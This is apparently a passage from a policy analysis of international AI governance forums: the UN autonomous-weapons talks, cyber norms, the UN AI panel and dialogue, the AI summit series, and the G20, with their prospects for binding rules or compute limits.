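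In November the parties had to write a mandate for the next stage, so they could no longer avoid the question of binding rules. About a hundred wanted a treaty. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, and says Russian objections to procedure forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules drafted within a year, while the United States proposed allowing five years. Under the final mandate, states are asked to develop an instrument "by consensus", so a single country can block the result again in 2028.

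Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the UK, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. All of them develop weapons that use AI. Germany had backed the September call for control of frontier AI two months earlier, so a government's support for oversight in one forum is weak evidence of its position where its own industry is more exposed. China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to consider one. But in earlier talks it had defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that the ban might restrict few real systems.

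A hundred votes out of 128 would have been enough under a two-thirds rule. But the three main opponents could then have refused to join, as the nuclear powers did when other states adopted a ban on nuclear weapons at the UN in 2017. Deciding by consensus kept the military powers in the talks but meant leaving out the duty that most other states wanted. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the new mandate a "concrete result". It sets a date, but not for a binding treaty.

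Cyber diplomacy began earlier and made somewhat more progress. The UN first convened an expert group in 2004, and The Indian Express notes that the group spent a decade establishing that international law applies in cyberspace. The group produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015 but deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. It had only 25 members, so a small group does not guarantee agreement when it includes the main rivals.

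In 2018 the General Assembly created two groups, one sponsored by Russia and open to every state, the other an expert group backed by the United States. Both endorsed the same eleven norms in 2021. A permanent UN body has since replaced the open group, but its decisions are still not binding. The columnist argues that the norms were useful even so, because they created habits of consultation and a common vocabulary. These could help with incident notices, where governments need to agree on what they are reporting. They are a poor basis for a compute limit, and a ten-year process would finish many generations of models too late.

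### The forums available in 2027

The UN's two new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, don't face the same vetoes. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the General Assembly resolution that created them. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can therefore work without American approval, and a factual report that many governments trust would help negotiators who disagree about the risks. But the panel can't prescribe policy, and neither body covers military AI.

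The dialogue brings all UN member states together but has no mandate to write rules. The resolution set its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027, so it has little record to judge. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The United States opposes this approach, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI at the Security Council in September, according to The Indian Express. For now, the UN is a better place to gather support among user states than to negotiate limits on the leading AI state.

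The Geneva summit in June 2027 will continue a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. There the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, to which 33 countries had contributed by January 2025. Later summits have focused less on safety, and the United States and the UK did not sign the Paris declaration of 2025. Each host chooses a new agenda, and no permanent staff continue the negotiations between meetings.

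The Geneva meeting could be more productive if Switzerland started talks on a text several months beforehand. States could adopt a finished agreement on incident notices or testing standards during two days of speeches, but they could not draft one in that time. Swiss diplomats have recent experience from chairing both the Council of Europe's AI negotiations and the weapons conference.

The G20, which the UK chairs in 2027, is small enough for real bargaining. Its members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The leading AI states and many of the middle powers could negotiate there together, which would avoid some of the problems of letting either group go first. The British prime minister's hope of brokering an agreement at the G20 is more plausible than it would be in a forum without China or the United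 States.

The G20 works by consensus and can't make binding law. In 2019 its members endorsed AI principles that left each government free to decide how to apply them. In 2021 its leaders backed a minimum tax on large companies that 136 countries had accepted, which shows that the group can help launch a much wider agreement. But in January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States.

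The G20 also leaves out important suppliers. The Netherlands is often invited but is not a member in its own right, and Taiwan has no seat. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow its nuclear arrangement. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors. A compute limit negotiated in the G20 would need a similar arrangement before inspectors could count chips at the Taiwanese factories that make most of them.
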